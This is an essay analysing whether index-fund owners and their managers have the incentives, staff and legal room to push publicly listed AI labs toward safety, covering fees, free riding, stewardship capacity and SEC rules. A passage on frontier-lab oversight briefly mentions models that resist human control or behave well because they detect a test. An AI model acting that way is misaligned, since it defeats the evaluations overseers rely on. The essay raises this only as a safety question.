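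Second, a portfolio full of AI companies is more vulnerable to an AI accident. Even an accident that did little physical damage could lead to a public backlash or a ban, and investors would then lose money on a third of the index at once. They therefore have a reason to prevent medium-sized accidents, which would once have hurt only a small part of their savings.

### Rivals that take the risk instead

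Condon's calculation assumes that nobody else pumps the oil that ExxonMobil and Chevron leave in the ground. Kahan and Rock point out that BlackRock's funds would lose money if competitors' extra production wiped out more than 35% of the benefit. They cite an estimate that competitors replace about half of a cut in American fossil fuel production. At that rate, the benefit would shrink to $4.85 billion, and the funds' gain of $3.4 billion would become a loss of about $1.5 billion.

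Labs face a similar problem. Rick Alexander, a campaigner for universal ownership whom Kahan and Rock quote, has the best reply. He argues that a universal owner also owns a careful lab's competitors, so it gets back much of the profit the lab gives up.

The model supports him, but only for competitors in the portfolio. Suppose half of the danger returns because a rival takes the same gamble. If the investor owns the rival, about half of the lost profit returns too, and the limit stays at 0.29%, though the pressure achieves only half as much. If the rival is outside the portfolio, none of the profit returns to the investor, and the limit doubles to 0.58%, or rises to 2.9% if nine tenths of the danger returns. OpenAI's listing would therefore strengthen the investors' case for restraint by bringing another large competitor into their portfolios. Labs that remain private or belong to foreign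 governments would still be outside them.

Kahan and Rock are much more optimistic about steps that cost a company little or nothing. ExxonMobil could stop projects that barely make money, for example. A diversified investor then needs to know only that a step reduces harm, not by how much or what competitors will do. For a lab, such steps might include publishing test results or reporting accidents. But cheap steps usually prevent less harm than expensive ones.

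They also raise a legal objection. Under American corporate law, directors are expected to promote the value of their own company for all its shareholders, regardless of what else some of those shareholders own. Gordon (2023) replied that boards may already run a company to suit a controlling shareholder, so they should be free to accommodate diversified ones. A court in Delaware, whose law governs many American corporations, has since ruled on the question. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), directors may consider diversified investors' interests but have no duty to do so unless the company chooses to bind itself.

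### Savers with different portfolios and horizons

Many people who invest through index funds own only one part of the market. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) simulated how an emissions cut would affect the 20 Big Three index funds with the largest stakes in ExxonMobil. He assumed that the cut would take $1 trillion off the value of oil companies and add $1.2 trillion to the value of all other companies. State Street's energy fund lost $4.2 billion, while its S&P 500 fund, which was 16 times as large, gained only $2.6 billion. State Street's funds lost money overall, although the market gained. When Tallarita assumed that large companies benefit proportionally less than small ones, most of the 20 funds lost money.

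The same conflict is likely over AI. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 or the technology industry have more to lose from restraint than funds that own the whole market, and the Nasdaq-100 funds are among the first required to buy the labs' shares. The problem is smaller for many pension funds because, as Condon notes, they pay all their members from a single pool of investments, so no member has a different portfolio from the others.

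Savers also differ in when they need the money. Tallarita argues that investors care far too little about the distant future, because the stock market discounts future gains at 7% a year or more, while most experts would discount climate damage at 1% to 3%. He imagines a fund that owns 1% of the economy and could prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2100. In 2023, preventing that damage would be worth between $1 billion and $2 billion to the fund at a discount rate of 2% to 3%, but only $55 million at 7%.

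This objection is much weaker for AI if the danger is near. The fund's share of a $1 trillion disaster is $10 billion. If the disaster is ten years away, preventing it is worth $8.2 billion to the fund today at a 2% discount rate and $5.1 billion at 7%. The higher rate makes investors somewhat less careful, but not indifferent.

In theory, an investor who plans to sell her shares in three years should still care about a danger ten years away, because the price she gets will depend on what buyers expect to happen later. If a lab becomes safer and investors notice, her shares rise at once. But if share prices don't reflect the danger, she might ignore it. Tallarita cites a survey in which most investment managers thought the market underestimates climate risk, and there is little reason to expect it to do better with a kind of disaster that has never happened.

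### Disagreement over the size of the danger

Two people with identical portfolios can also disagree about what the lab should do. Someone who thinks the early release adds a 1% chance of disaster expects it to cost the market's owners $365 billion, while someone who thinks it adds 0.1% expects them to gain about $99 billion. Both are following the same rule, so more diversification won't resolve their disagreement. Similarly, studies cited by Tallarita found that the effect of flood risk on house prices depended on whether local people believed in climate change.

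People can worry a great deal about AI and still approve each step toward it. The model's probability is the risk added by a single decision, which is much smaller than the total danger. Suppose a diversified owner believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing the disaster, and that one early release accounts for a hundredth of that risk. The release adds 0.05%, which is below the 0.29% limit, so she should vote for it.

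However, investors don't need to agree on the exact risk, as long as their estimates are on the same side of the limit. Someone who puts the risk of the early release at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both vote no. Investors on opposite sides still have a reason to find out who is right. If the risk is 1%, releasing the model costs them an expected $365 billion, and if it is 0.1%, holding the model back costs them about $99 billion. So even divided shareholders could agree to ask for independent testing and better disclosure, which is close to what Gordon recommends.

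### Harms that no portfolio records

Even a diversified portfolio leaves out a large part of the world. Tallarita reports that public companies produced only just over a quarter of American GDP in 2019. He also found that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, which have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its GDP, provided only 8% of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. A disaster that mostly struck small businesses or poor countries might barely affect an American pension.

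The most important thing this calculation omits is loss of life. Suppose criminals used a lab's model in an attack that killed a million people, destroyed the lab and lowered the value of other companies by only 0.1%. With the same *G* and *L* as before, the diversified owner would accept a risk of up to 9.4%, almost as much as the lab's own shareholders would accept. If each death were counted as a $5 million loss, the limit would be 2.3%.

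Human extinction is an even harder case, because investors can't lose more than everything they own. In purely financial terms, losing every company is about twice as bad as losing half of them, so the diversified owner's limit falls only from 0.29% to 0.15%. Counting eight billion lives at even $1 million each would lower the limit to about 0.002%, or one in 54,000.

One answer is that investors care about more than their investments. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) argue that companies should pursue shareholder welfare, meaning whatever their shareholders want all things considered, including their ethical concerns. They were replying to the economist Milton Friedman, who thought companies should make money and leave good causes to individuals.

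Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that companies should leave charity to shareholders, who can donate their dividends as easily as the company can donate its profit. But they point out that many harms are inseparable from the business that causes them. For example, shareholders who worry about mass shootings may do more good by stopping Walmart from selling high-capacity gun magazines than by giving the profits to a gun control group. An AI disaster is a clear case of an inseparable harm, because no donation would undo it.

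In their model, shareholders choose between a dirty option, which is more profitable, and a clean one, which does no harm. Each shareholder gives other people's losses a weight λ (lambda), from 0 for someone who ignores them to 1 for someone who counts them like her own. She votes for the clean option if

λ > (extra profit from the dirty option) / (harm to other people)

In the example above, the early release with a 1% risk is worth $135 billion to the lab's shareholders. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of harm to other people, the expected harm is $1 trillion. Even a shareholder who owns no other company should then vote against the release if she gives other people's losses more than 13.5% of the weight she gives her own.

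The argument fills the gap that universal ownership leaves, but it gives up that theory's main attraction, which is that it applies even to selfish investors. It also requires somebody to ask savers what they want. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible for a company's conduct only when they have a say in it, and will otherwise hold shares in a harmful company without complaint. Most index fund investors have no such say. ProMarket's *Where Friedman Was Wrong* describes a possible remedy, in which savers choose mutual funds that match their values and pension fund members occasionally vote on general objectives.

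Asking savers wouldn't guarantee caution either. Some would care most about the diseases that AI might cure and would vote to go faster. Shareholders are also a minority of humanity, and the rich own most of the shares, so everyone else would have to rely on shareholders' consciences.

### How closely the investor's interest matches the public's

A diversified owner would still protect the public better than a founder with most of her wealth in one lab. Even the critics accept a version of this. Kahan and Rock think universal owners have much stronger reasons to prevent harm to other companies than a single company's managers or undiversified shareholders do, and Tallarita says much the same about climate risk.

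Diversified investors' interests match the public's most closely for a disaster that is likely to happen soon, that would wreck large companies in rich countries, and that a lab would risk mainly for its own profit. A cyberattack that shut down banks and power grids would be an example. Diversified investors would want to prevent it for selfish reasons, though less strongly than the public would, because they wouldn't count the suffering.

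The two interests may be opposed on job losses. If AI lets companies replace half of their office workers, profits could rise across the market, and diversified investors would gain from the lost wages. They would object only if unemployment reduced spending or caused enough unrest to hurt business. Gordon includes social instability among the dangers that index funds should try to reduce, but more tentatively than climate change or financial crises.

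Diversified investors could also be too cautious. If a new model led to cheap medicines, most of the benefit might go to patients, and hardly any of it would appear in share prices. An investor who weighed only financial gains and losses could then oppose a release that the public would be right to want.

So the second premise is partly true. Diversified investors have good reason to want labs to take less risk for their own benefit when it could cause widespread economic damage. That reason is weaker, and could disappear, when the same decision would make most of the investors' other companies richer. Their interest is clearest in cheap precautions and better information about the danger, and much less certain in slowing AI down.

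## Fund managers' incentives: who pays for engagement and who gains

Savers who own the whole market often have a reason to want AI labs to be careful, but the votes are usually cast by their fund managers, who are paid through fees. The third premise is that these managers earn enough from engagement to justify its cost. Engagement here means direct contact with a company's leaders, by letter, phone or meeting, and the research needed to do it well.

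### What a small fee does to a large gain

A cheap index fund charges about 0.05% a year, or 50 cents for every $1,000 invested. Suppose a manager's funds hold 5% of a lab worth $1.5 trillion, a stake of $75 billion, and the manager persuades the lab to do something that raises its value by 1%. The manager's clients gain $750 million. The manager's fee on that gain is $375,000 a year.

The manager usually pays for engagement out of its own fees. If the engagement cost $1 million a year, the clients would want it, but the manager would lose $625,000 a year on it.

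The $375,000 is only one year's income, and a lasting gain brings in fees every year. Brav, Malenko and Malenko (2022), in *Corporate Governance Implications of the Growth in Indexing*, show how to value the later years. If the stake grows by 5% a year and the manager discounts future income at 10%, the fees are together worth $375,000 divided by the 5% difference between the two rates. That is $7.5 million, or 1% of what the clients gain. A manager that spent $20 million on the engagement would therefore lose money, even though its clients would gain far more than that.

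The cost would be trivial if clients paid it. If a manager with $12 trillion in assets spent $10 million a year on AI stewardship and charged it to its funds, a client with $50,000 invested would pay about four cents a year.

A percentage fee affects how much work a fund manager does more than which side it takes. The manager earns more when its clients' investments rise, so the fee gives it no reason to vote against their interests, and voting on a proposal already on the ballot costs little. But the fee gives it little reason to pay for expensive work, such as hiring people who can judge whether a lab's safety tests are any good.

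This is less true of a manager whose funds charge different fees. $1 billion in a technology fund that charges 0.5% earns the manager as much as $10 billion in an index fund that charges 0.05%. If a safety measure hurt the first fund and helped the second, the manager could lose money by supporting it, even though the measure would benefit most of its clients' savings. *Giant Asset Managers, the Big Three, and Index Investing* (Lund and Robertson, 2023) criticizes treating the Big Three and index funds as the same thing.

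A 5% stake is also far more than any of the Big Three is likely to have in a listed lab today. *The Economics of Investor Engagement* (Heath, Macciocchi and Ringgenberg, 2025, revised August 2026) puts the average fee at 0.051% for Vanguard and 0.098% for State Street. If SpaceX rose by 1%, the clients behind Vanguard's estimated $5.2 billion stake would gain $52 million, and Vanguard would earn about an extra $27,000 a year. State Street charges more but holds less, and would also earn about an extra $27,000 a year.

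### Rivals that gain without paying

When the lab's value rises by 1%, its shareholders gain $15 billion, and 95% of that goes to people who aren't the manager's clients. Some of them invest through rival index funds. Two funds that track the same index hold the same shares in the same proportions, so a rise in the lab's share price increases both funds' returns equally. The manager that engaged with the lab therefore can't advertise a better return than its rival. If it raised its fee to cover the cost of engagement, its clients would do slightly worse than the rival's.

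Suppose three managers each hold 5% of the lab and charge a 0.05% fee. If any one engages successfully, each earns $375,000 more a year. If engagement costs $300,000 a year, one manager would profit by acting alone, but it would keep only $75,000 while the other two would each keep the full $375,000. Each would therefore rather wait for another to act. If engagement costs $500,000 a year, none would act alone, even though the three together would earn an extra $1.125 million a year and their clients would gain $2.25 billion.

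Free riding of this kind doesn't rule out engagement. Brav and colleagues point out that one manager may still engage if its own fees cover the cost, while the others do nothing. This is most likely when engagement is cheap.

The end of the lock-ups could make the problem worse. Brav and colleagues compare two funds that each own 4% of a $10 billion company when its value rises by 1%. A hedge fund that keeps a fifth of its profits, on top of a 1.5% annual fee, gains $1.76 million. A mutual fund that charges 0.5% gains $400,000 in present value, and at 0.05% it would gain $40,000. Venture funds usually charge roughly as hedge funds do. As they sell their shares in the labs to index funds, ownership passes from investors who keep a large part of any gain to managers who keep very little. But venture funds are motivated to make the labs more valuable, which may not make them safer.

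### The case that managers underinvest

Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) argued that fund managers bear the full cost of stewardship but capture only a small fraction of the benefit. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) developed this argument for index funds in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*. They concluded that managers have strong incentives to spend less on stewardship than would best serve the funds' investors. They also expected managers to defer too much to company leaders, partly to win or keep business from them.

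*Index Fund Stewardship* (2018) gives the example of a $1 billion position that stewardship could make 0.1% more valuable. If the manager owned the shares itself, it would be willing to spend up to $1 million on stewardship. With a fee of 0.5%, it would spend no more than $5,000, according to slides by Bebchuk and Hirst (2018).

The $5,000 seems to be a single year's fee. Under Brav and colleagues' assumptions, the future fees would be worth $100,000, or a tenth of the clients' gain. But 0.5% is a high fee for an index fund, and at 0.05% the future fees would be worth $10,000.

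Bebchuk and Hirst also estimated that BlackRock spent less than $5,000 a year on stewardship for each $1 billion position, and Vanguard and State Street less than $2,500, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020). At its rate, Vanguard would spend less than $13,000 a year on its SpaceX stake. But the estimates are averages over thousands of companies, and managers give their largest holdings more attention.

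Bebchuk and Hirst expect much better oversight from index funds than from scattered individuals holding the same shares, and they don't rank index funds below actively managed mutual funds. They also accept that a sense of duty, or the fear of looking negligent, may lead managers to do more than the fees alone would justify.

They also reject the fear that index fund managers will weaken competition between the companies they own. If managers have so little reason to work on any one company, they are unlikely to coordinate a whole industry. The same reasoning suggests they won't organize a joint slowdown among AI labs.

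### The reply from size

A tiny percentage of an enormous sum can still be a lot of money. Lewellen and Lewellen (2022), in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance*, estimated how much an institution's annual fees would rise if one of its holdings gained 1%. They used the holdings that large investors report to the American regulator, and counted two effects:

- **The direct effect** is the fee on the extra value, as in the example above.
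- **The flow effect** is the fee on new money that clients bring in because the manager has done better than its competitors. It depends on how much more of its portfolio the manager has in that company than its competitors do.

In 2017, the average institution would have earned an extra $129,000 a year in management fees if one of its stockholdings had risen 1% in value. The gain ranged from $19,600 for investments in small companies to $307,600 for investments in large ones. Brav and colleagues report a figure of $133,000 for five big index fund managers (the Big Three, Dimensional and Schwab). Nearly all of that came from the direct effect of charging fees on more valuable assets. Very little came from attracting new money, because an index fund's holdings hardly differ from the index and so a rise in one stock barely lifts the fund's performance relative to it.

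An earlier draft, *Institutional investors and corporate governance* (Lewellen and Lewellen 2018), compared large institutions with activist investors, who buy at least 5% of a company and try to change it. The five largest institutions stood to gain $255,600 a year from a 1% rise in a company's value. A typical activist stood to gain $126,300, plus performance fees equivalent to $219,600 a year. But the draft assumed that every institution charges a 0.5% fee, while its own estimates for Vanguard and State Street were about 0.1%, so it overstates those two managers' gains roughly fivefold. Brav and colleagues note that activists also choose companies that look easy to improve, so a 1% gain probably takes them less effort.

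Kahan and Rock (2020) concluded in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* that Vanguard has as much reason to vote carefully as a person who directly owns a twelfth as many shares as Vanguard's funds do. Vanguard's incentive is this strong, even though it keeps only about 1% of any gain, because large shareholders have more influence.

Let *k* be the fraction of its clients' gain that the manager keeps, and *a* its funds' stake. If influence over a vote is proportional to the stake, the manager's expected reward for voting well is proportional to *a* × *ka*. A direct owner with a stake *s* expects *s* × *s*. The two are equal when

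*s* = *a* × √*k*

If *k* is 1%, the manager has as much reason to vote carefully as a direct owner with a tenth as many shares. For a 5% stake in a $1.5 trillion lab, that owner would hold $7.5 billion of shares and would surely read the proposals before voting. But the formula holds only if larger stakes bring more influence. At SpaceX, Elon Musk has about 82% of the votes, so a bigger stake gives the manager hardly any more power to change the result. The manager then has only as much reason to vote carefully as a direct owner with a hundredth as many shares.

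Kahan and Rock also argue that a manager can reuse what it learns across many companies. Heath and colleagues found some support for this: passive managers with more companies in their portfolios paid less per engagement. A manager that learned how to judge an AI company's safety tests could use that knowledge at Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, and at OpenAI once it lists. But that is only a handful of companies, while a good policy on how boards should be elected applies to thousands.

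In *The New Titans of Wall Street*, Fisch, Hamdani and Davidoff Solomon (2019) instead emphasize competition for clients. Savers can leave an index fund at any time, and many would move to active funds, which choose their own shares, if those did better. Unlike index funds, active funds can sell the shares of a badly run company. Index fund managers try to reduce that advantage by improving governance across the market. Fisch and colleagues expect these managers to favor broad policies over detailed research on one company's operations.

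This is a plausible reason for an index fund manager to oppose bad governance in general, but a weaker reason to prevent an AI disaster. A disaster that hit the whole market would hurt active funds as well, so preventing it wouldn't win clients from them. The disaster would affect the competition for clients only if active managers foresaw it and sold in time.

### What managers have been willing to pay for

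Until recently, researchers could seldom see which companies a manager had contacted. Heath and colleagues collected this information from the stewardship reports of 11 managers between 2019 and 2023. They then estimated the costs and benefits that would explain the managers' choices. Their estimates therefore describe what managers seem to expect from engagement, which may differ from what it achieves.

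The value of the holding mattered most in whether managers engaged with a company. They engaged with 3% of the companies in which they held $10 million or less, and with 86% of those in which they held $10 billion or more. For holdings of similar size, passive managers engaged less than active ones. Passive managers seemed to expect engagement to have at least as large an effect on the company, but they kept less of the gain because their fees were lower.

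| Manager | Average fee | Kept per $1 of clients' gain | Spent in 2022 | Clients' expected gain | Manager's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 0.051% | 1.9 cents | $5.9 million | $275 million | $6.0 million |
| BlackRock | 0.211% | 8.0 cents | $5.8 million | $58 million | $4.5 million |
| State Street | 0.098% | 3.8 cents | $3.4 million | $59 million | $2.3 million |

On Heath and colleagues' estimates, the Big Three spent about $15 million on engagement and expected it to make their clients $392 million richer, or $26 for every dollar spent. Clients would presumably have wanted them to spend more, although an extra dollar might have returned less than $26.

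The figures in the third column are probably too high. About half of each comes from the assumption that clients bring in new money after good performance. Lewellen and Lewellen found that this effect was close to zero for index funds, and Bebchuk and Hirst argue that competition between index funds makes it exactly zero. But better returns might persuade people to save more overall, as Brav and colleagues suggest. Without the new money, Vanguard would keep a little less than one cent per dollar, close to the 1% in the first example.

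The same estimates give a rough idea of how large a stake in a lab a manager would need before contacting it. Vanguard's average engagement costs about $7,900, and Vanguard acts as though it raises a company's value by 0.0082%. Since Vanguard keeps 1.9 cents of each dollar its stake gains, the engagement covers its cost when the stake is about $5.1 billion. The break-even stake is about $4.6 billion for BlackRock and $5.5 billion for State Street.

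Vanguard's estimated SpaceX stake just reaches the average threshold for engagement, while State Street's $2.8 billion stake is about half that size. Managers often engage with companies below the threshold when they see a particular reason to, so either might contact SpaceX. If a lab joins the S&P 500 with a large float, the Big Three's stakes will be many times larger and meetings with them will be nearly certain.

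But a $10,000 engagement covers a few conversations and some preparation. It wouldn't pay for an independent check of a lab's safety tests. Heath and colleagues also found that managers were less likely to contact companies whose shares had done well or whose leaders were hard to remove, and a successful lab with a powerful founder would fit both descriptions.

Further growth of index funds might not increase spending on engagement much. When Heath and colleagues simulated a market in which passive managers held 90% of fund assets, the four passive managers in their sample spent $17.3 million a year on engagement, compared with $16.4 million in 2022.

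### When the danger covers the whole portfolio

The estimates so far concern the value of one company. Suppose instead that a manager with a $12 trillion portfolio persuades a lab to take a precaution that cuts the chance of a disaster wiping out the portfolio from, say, 1% to 0.99%. The expected saving for clients is 0.01% of the portfolio, or $1.2 billion. At a fee of 0.05%, that is worth $600,000 a year to the manager, or $12 million in total if future fees are valued as before.

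This is more than the manager would earn from raising the value of a 5% stake in the lab by 1%. It also doesn't depend on how much of the lab the manager owns, which matters because index funds own little of the labs. $600,000 would pay for 60 engagements a year at $10,000 each. In theory, a danger to the whole economy gives managers a better reason to act than an ordinary problem at one company.

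If the manager thought there was only a one in ten chance that the lab would listen, the expected reward would fall to $60,000. The precaution might also reduce the lab's profits. If it took 1% off the lab's value, a manager with a 5% stake would lose $375,000 a year in fees, most of the $600,000, while one with a 0.2% stake would lose only $15,000.

A harder problem is that nobody would see the benefit. A manager's fees rise when a company's shares rise, but in the disaster example the manager would have earned the same fees without doing anything in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. If investors understood that the lab had become safer, share prices might rise by 0.01% across the market, which would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily price movements.

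Even a visible improvement at a lab would be hard to credit to one fund manager. Brav and colleagues note that engagement often happens in private, and that each company has many shareholders who could have caused a change. The lab's own staff, a regulator or a competitor's accident might equally have made it more cautious. A stewardship team asking for a bigger budget therefore couldn't demonstrate a benefit to justify the cost.

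The evidence suggests that managers respond mainly to what they can gain at each company. Heath and colleagues found that the size of a manager's stake mattered far more to engagement than anything else they measured, and that a company's social responsibility score made almost no difference. A manager worried about systemic risk should instead pay most attention to the companies that could do the most damage, even if its stakes in them are small. Social responsibility scores are a poor measure of the danger from AI, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it gives little reason to expect managers to act on the $600,000.

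The third premise therefore seems true when engagement is cheap and mostly false when it is expensive. Fees can justify a meeting with a lab or a careful vote, but they are unlikely to pay for the expertise a manager would need to make specific safety demands.

### Reputation and business with the labs

Reputation could change this calculation. A manager with $12 trillion would earn the same $600,000 a year by attracting $1.2 billion of new money, the size of one large pension fund's account. Fisch and colleagues suggest that active governance can work as marketing, and BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, has written well-known public letters to company leaders. If enough clients chose managers for their record on AI, the added fees would cover the cost of stewardship.

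But a manager that seemed hostile to AI, or too political, could also lose a $1.2 billion account and with it the same $600,000. A manager that cares about its reputation also has more reason to publish a policy than to spend money on private pressure that clients won't hear about.

BlackRock also has a financial interest in the growth of AI. It backs the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which set out to invest an initial $30 billion in data centers and energy and which xAI joined in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *Nvidia and xAI join BlackRock's USD30 billion AI infrastructure fund*. Another partner, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, EnterpriseAM reported.

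These ties don't show that BlackRock would be lenient with the labs, but they could matter more to it than the fees from preventing a disaster. If BlackRock earned 1% a year for managing $30 billion of data centers and power plants, it would receive $300 million a year, 500 times the $600,000 in the example. A slowdown in AI that protected its index fund clients could leave some of those data centers empty.

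## Stewardship teams: staff, time and legal limits

The fourth premise is that fund managers have the staff and the legal freedom to press a lab on safety. Their fees can pay for a meeting, but they also need staff who have time to attend, know what to ask and are legally free to ask it.

### A year's work

Most of a stewardship team's work is voting. Before each company's annual meeting, it decides how to cast its clients' votes on directors, executive pay, the auditor and anything else on the ballot. For the rest of the year, it revises its voting policies and talks to directors and executives.

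More than 60 people work on stewardship for BlackRock's index funds, up from 16 in 2009 (BlackRock, 2026). In 2025 they voted on 154,644 proposals at 12,389 companies and held 2,373 meetings with 1,811 companies. If 60 people each worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing else, they would have 108,000 hours in total, or 8.7 hours (about one working day) for each company where they voted.

The table adds figures from Vanguard's *2025 Annual Report Investment Stewardship* and State Street Investment Management's *Stewardship report 2025* (2026). State Street does not give a headcount for its team, so the last column assumes 60 people at each firm. That is probably too many for Vanguard and State Street, because BlackRock calls its team one of the largest in the industry.

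| Manager | Voted at, in 2025 | Proposals | Engagements | Time per proposal with 60 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | 12,389 companies | 154,644 | 2,373 | 42 minutes |
| Vanguard | 13,432 companies | 190,710 | 1,542 | 34 minutes |
| State Street | About 24,600 meetings | About 217,700 | Over 1,500 | 30 minutes |

Few proposals get the average amount of time. At BlackRock, an outside vendor applies the firm's guidelines to routine items, and analysts handle the contentious ones. Companies also request most of the meetings. A lab that would rather not discuss its safety tests doesn't need to request a meeting, though the manager could still ask for one.

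BlackRock's stewardship team has nearly quadrupled since 2009, but the value of the shares it votes has also grown. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated several years ago that BlackRock spent less than $5,000 a year on stewardship for each $1 billion position. The index team now votes about three quarters of $7.7 trillion in shares under its standard policies. If each of its 60 members costs $300,000 a year, BlackRock spends about $3,100 a year per $1 billion of those shares. Spending would reach $5,000 per $1 billion only if each member cost more than $480,000.

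### Two teams instead of one

The Big Three have recently divided their voting between separate teams, each with its own policy and decision-makers, according to *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship*. BlackRock has a team of 13 for its actively managed funds and another team for clients with climate goals, whose index funds hold about 2% of the public shares BlackRock manages. State Street's second team serves clients who choose its sustainability policy.

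Vanguard has gone further and divided its index funds between two voting teams. Since the start of 2026, one team has voted the shares held by its global index strategies. The other votes the shares held by index funds that cover a single sector or style of company, and by funds that pick shares by formula. Georgeson's *Vanguard 2026 Policy update* (2026) explains that the split responds to criticism that too many votes were in one place. It should also help Vanguard comply with rules that cap how much of certain companies one owner may hold.

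Splitting a team leaves the total number of votes unchanged but makes them less certain to all go the same way. Suppose Vanguard's funds had 6% of the votes at a lab, 5% with the first team and 1% with the second. If the teams voted on opposite sides, their net vote would be 4% instead of 6%. Disagreements may be rare, since Vanguard has organized both teams' policies around the same four topics.

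The loss of time could be larger. If each of two 30-person teams had to follow all 13,432 companies, it would have four hours per company instead of eight.

In theory, the split could still help universal owners, whose interests can differ from those of investors in a technology fund. A team that voted only on behalf of whole-market funds could put universal owners' interests first. But neither of Vanguard's teams has yet said that it will consider how one company affects the rest of the portfolio.

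### What a frontier lab would require

A useful conversation with a frontier lab would have to cover its test results, its security and its training decisions.

Labs test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it would resist human control. A reassuring result means little if the tests were too weak, or if the model behaved well because it detected the test. The main security question is who could steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Training decisions include what behavior the lab rewards and who can stop a run when something looks wrong.

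Some of the most useful questions need no technical knowledge. A stewardship team used to asking banks who can overrule a trading desk can ask a lab who can overrule a product launch, whether the board sees the test results before the launch, and how often the lab has delayed a release. Judging the answers is harder. If the lab replies that its model passed every test, a generalist would struggle to tell whether the tests were any good.

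BlackRock lists its stewardship team's professional backgrounds as investment, finance, data analytics, communications, consulting, technology, law and policy. State Street lists audit, governance, corporate strategy, environmental management, regulation and economics for its team. Neither mentions AI safety or computer security, though BlackRock's "technology" could include them.

Asset managers could afford to hire specialists. Five people at $500,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, about a seventh of the $18 million that BlackRock's index team would cost at $300,000 per person. The specialists could work on Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft as well as the newly listed labs. The obstacle is that managers have only a weak incentive to pay for them.

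Even specialists would see little that the lab had not published. American securities rules generally stop a company from giving important unpublished information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it secret. Investors who have such information generally can't trade on it, and an index fund has to trade whenever savers add or withdraw money. A stewardship team could accept secret test results only if it were kept separate from the people who trade, and most managers would probably prefer not to receive them. It would be simpler to ask the lab to publish more, or to let an outside expert check its tests and publish the findings.

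### Whether a giant lab would get more attention

One objection to these averages is that no manager spreads its time evenly across companies. BlackRock met 15% of the companies at which it voted, but those companies made up about 64% of the value of its clients' shares. Vanguard met 10% of its companies, and those made up 66% of the value. Georgeson also notes that State Street considers its resources and the size of its holding in a company when it applies its principles.

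If BlackRock's index team divided its 108,000 hours a year in proportion to the value of each holding, a $5.2 billion stake in a lab (the size of Vanguard's estimated stake in SpaceX) would get 73 hours, or about two weeks of one person's time. A $75 billion stake, 5% of a lab worth $1.5 trillion, would get about 1,050 hours, which is 120 times the average and about seven months of one person's time.

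The reply is therefore right about time. With seven months, an analyst could read everything a lab publishes, talk to outside experts and prepare thoroughly for several meetings. If the labs enter the S&P 500 with large floats, lack of time will no longer be a good excuse, but lack of expertise still could be. A specialist in executive pay won't be able to tell whether a safety test was too easy just by spending more hours on it.

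### What the managers say about AI

The Big Three have so far treated AI mainly as one of many business risks that directors should oversee. Vanguard found that boards were recruiting directors with AI skills, and that many boards considered AI a significant risk. State Street published a paper in 2025 on how technology companies handle AI and other new technologies. AI is not one of BlackRock's five priorities for its meetings with companies, though it would fit under strategy or board quality.

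In 2025, for example, a shareholder proposal asked Apple to report on how ethically it acquires and uses data for AI. Vanguard discussed AI oversight with executives and an independent director, read Apple's disclosures, and voted against the proposal after deciding that the disclosures already covered most of what it sought. This was a reasonable way to check what Apple had disclosed, but it would not have shown whether Apple's AI was safe.

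The French fund manager Amundi has gone further by asking companies to show meaningful human oversight of AI. Its list of harms includes discrimination, failures of child safety and civilian technology with military uses. The Big Three don't appear to have published comparable expectations, let alone any about a frontier lab's tests or security.

The general policies of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are a bigger obstacle, because they reject much of the reasoning behind universal ownership. BlackRock says that seeking outcomes for whole economies or societies is "the role of governments and policymakers", and it does not use stewardship to do so. It also leaves companies to decide how to manage their risks. Vanguard doesn't try to influence strategy or operations. State Street opposes shareholder proposals on any subject that the company itself has not found material, meaning important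 to its business. A lab could therefore keep State Street from supporting a proposal on catastrophic risk by concluding that the risk was immaterial.

A manager could still raise catastrophic risk under these policies by describing it as a danger to the lab's own shareholders, since an accident that killed thousands of people would probably ruin the lab. But that argument leaves out the losses in the rest of the portfolio.

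### Filing status and the line between talking and pressing

The law permits asset managers to do more than their own policies allow, but it is strictest about threats and joint campaigns, the usual ways investors get a company to do something it doesn't want to do.

An investor that owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake to the SEC. If it does not intend to influence who controls the company, it can use a short form, Schedule 13G. Otherwise it must file Schedule 13D, which requires much more disclosure and regular updates. Index fund managers own more than 5% of many large companies and trade constantly, so losing the short form would be a serious burden.

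SEC staff used to let investors keep the short form while discussing pay, social issues or the environment with a company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Making Sure Newly Cautious Shareholders Get the Information They Want*. The staff withdrew that view on February 11, 2025. An investor now risks losing the short form if it presses management to adopt a specific measure, for example by hinting that it will otherwise vote against a director, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *The Passive/Aggressive Investor*. The law firm White & Case (2025) thinks the new guidance is mainly meant for such threats.

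A manager can therefore tell a lab that directors should see the results of dangerous-capability tests before every release, and that it considers this when it votes. It can also vote against the chair and explain why afterwards. But it is risky for the manager to tell the lab beforehand that it won't support the chair unless the lab changes its policy. Avoiding this warning leaves the manager with less bargaining power, although a lab that knows the manager's opinions can often guess how it will vote.

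BlackRock paused its meetings with companies for about a week and now begins each one by describing itself as a passive investor, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock Resumes Talks With Companies Following SEC Guidance* (2025). *Both Vanguard and BlackRock Resume Engagements Following Corp Fin Guidance* (2025) reported that Vanguard resumed its meetings in early March. In The Star's *BlackRock, Vanguard trim company meetings under new SEC rules* (2025), a former BlackRock executive described a "chilling effect" and said managers often came to meetings in "listen-only mode".

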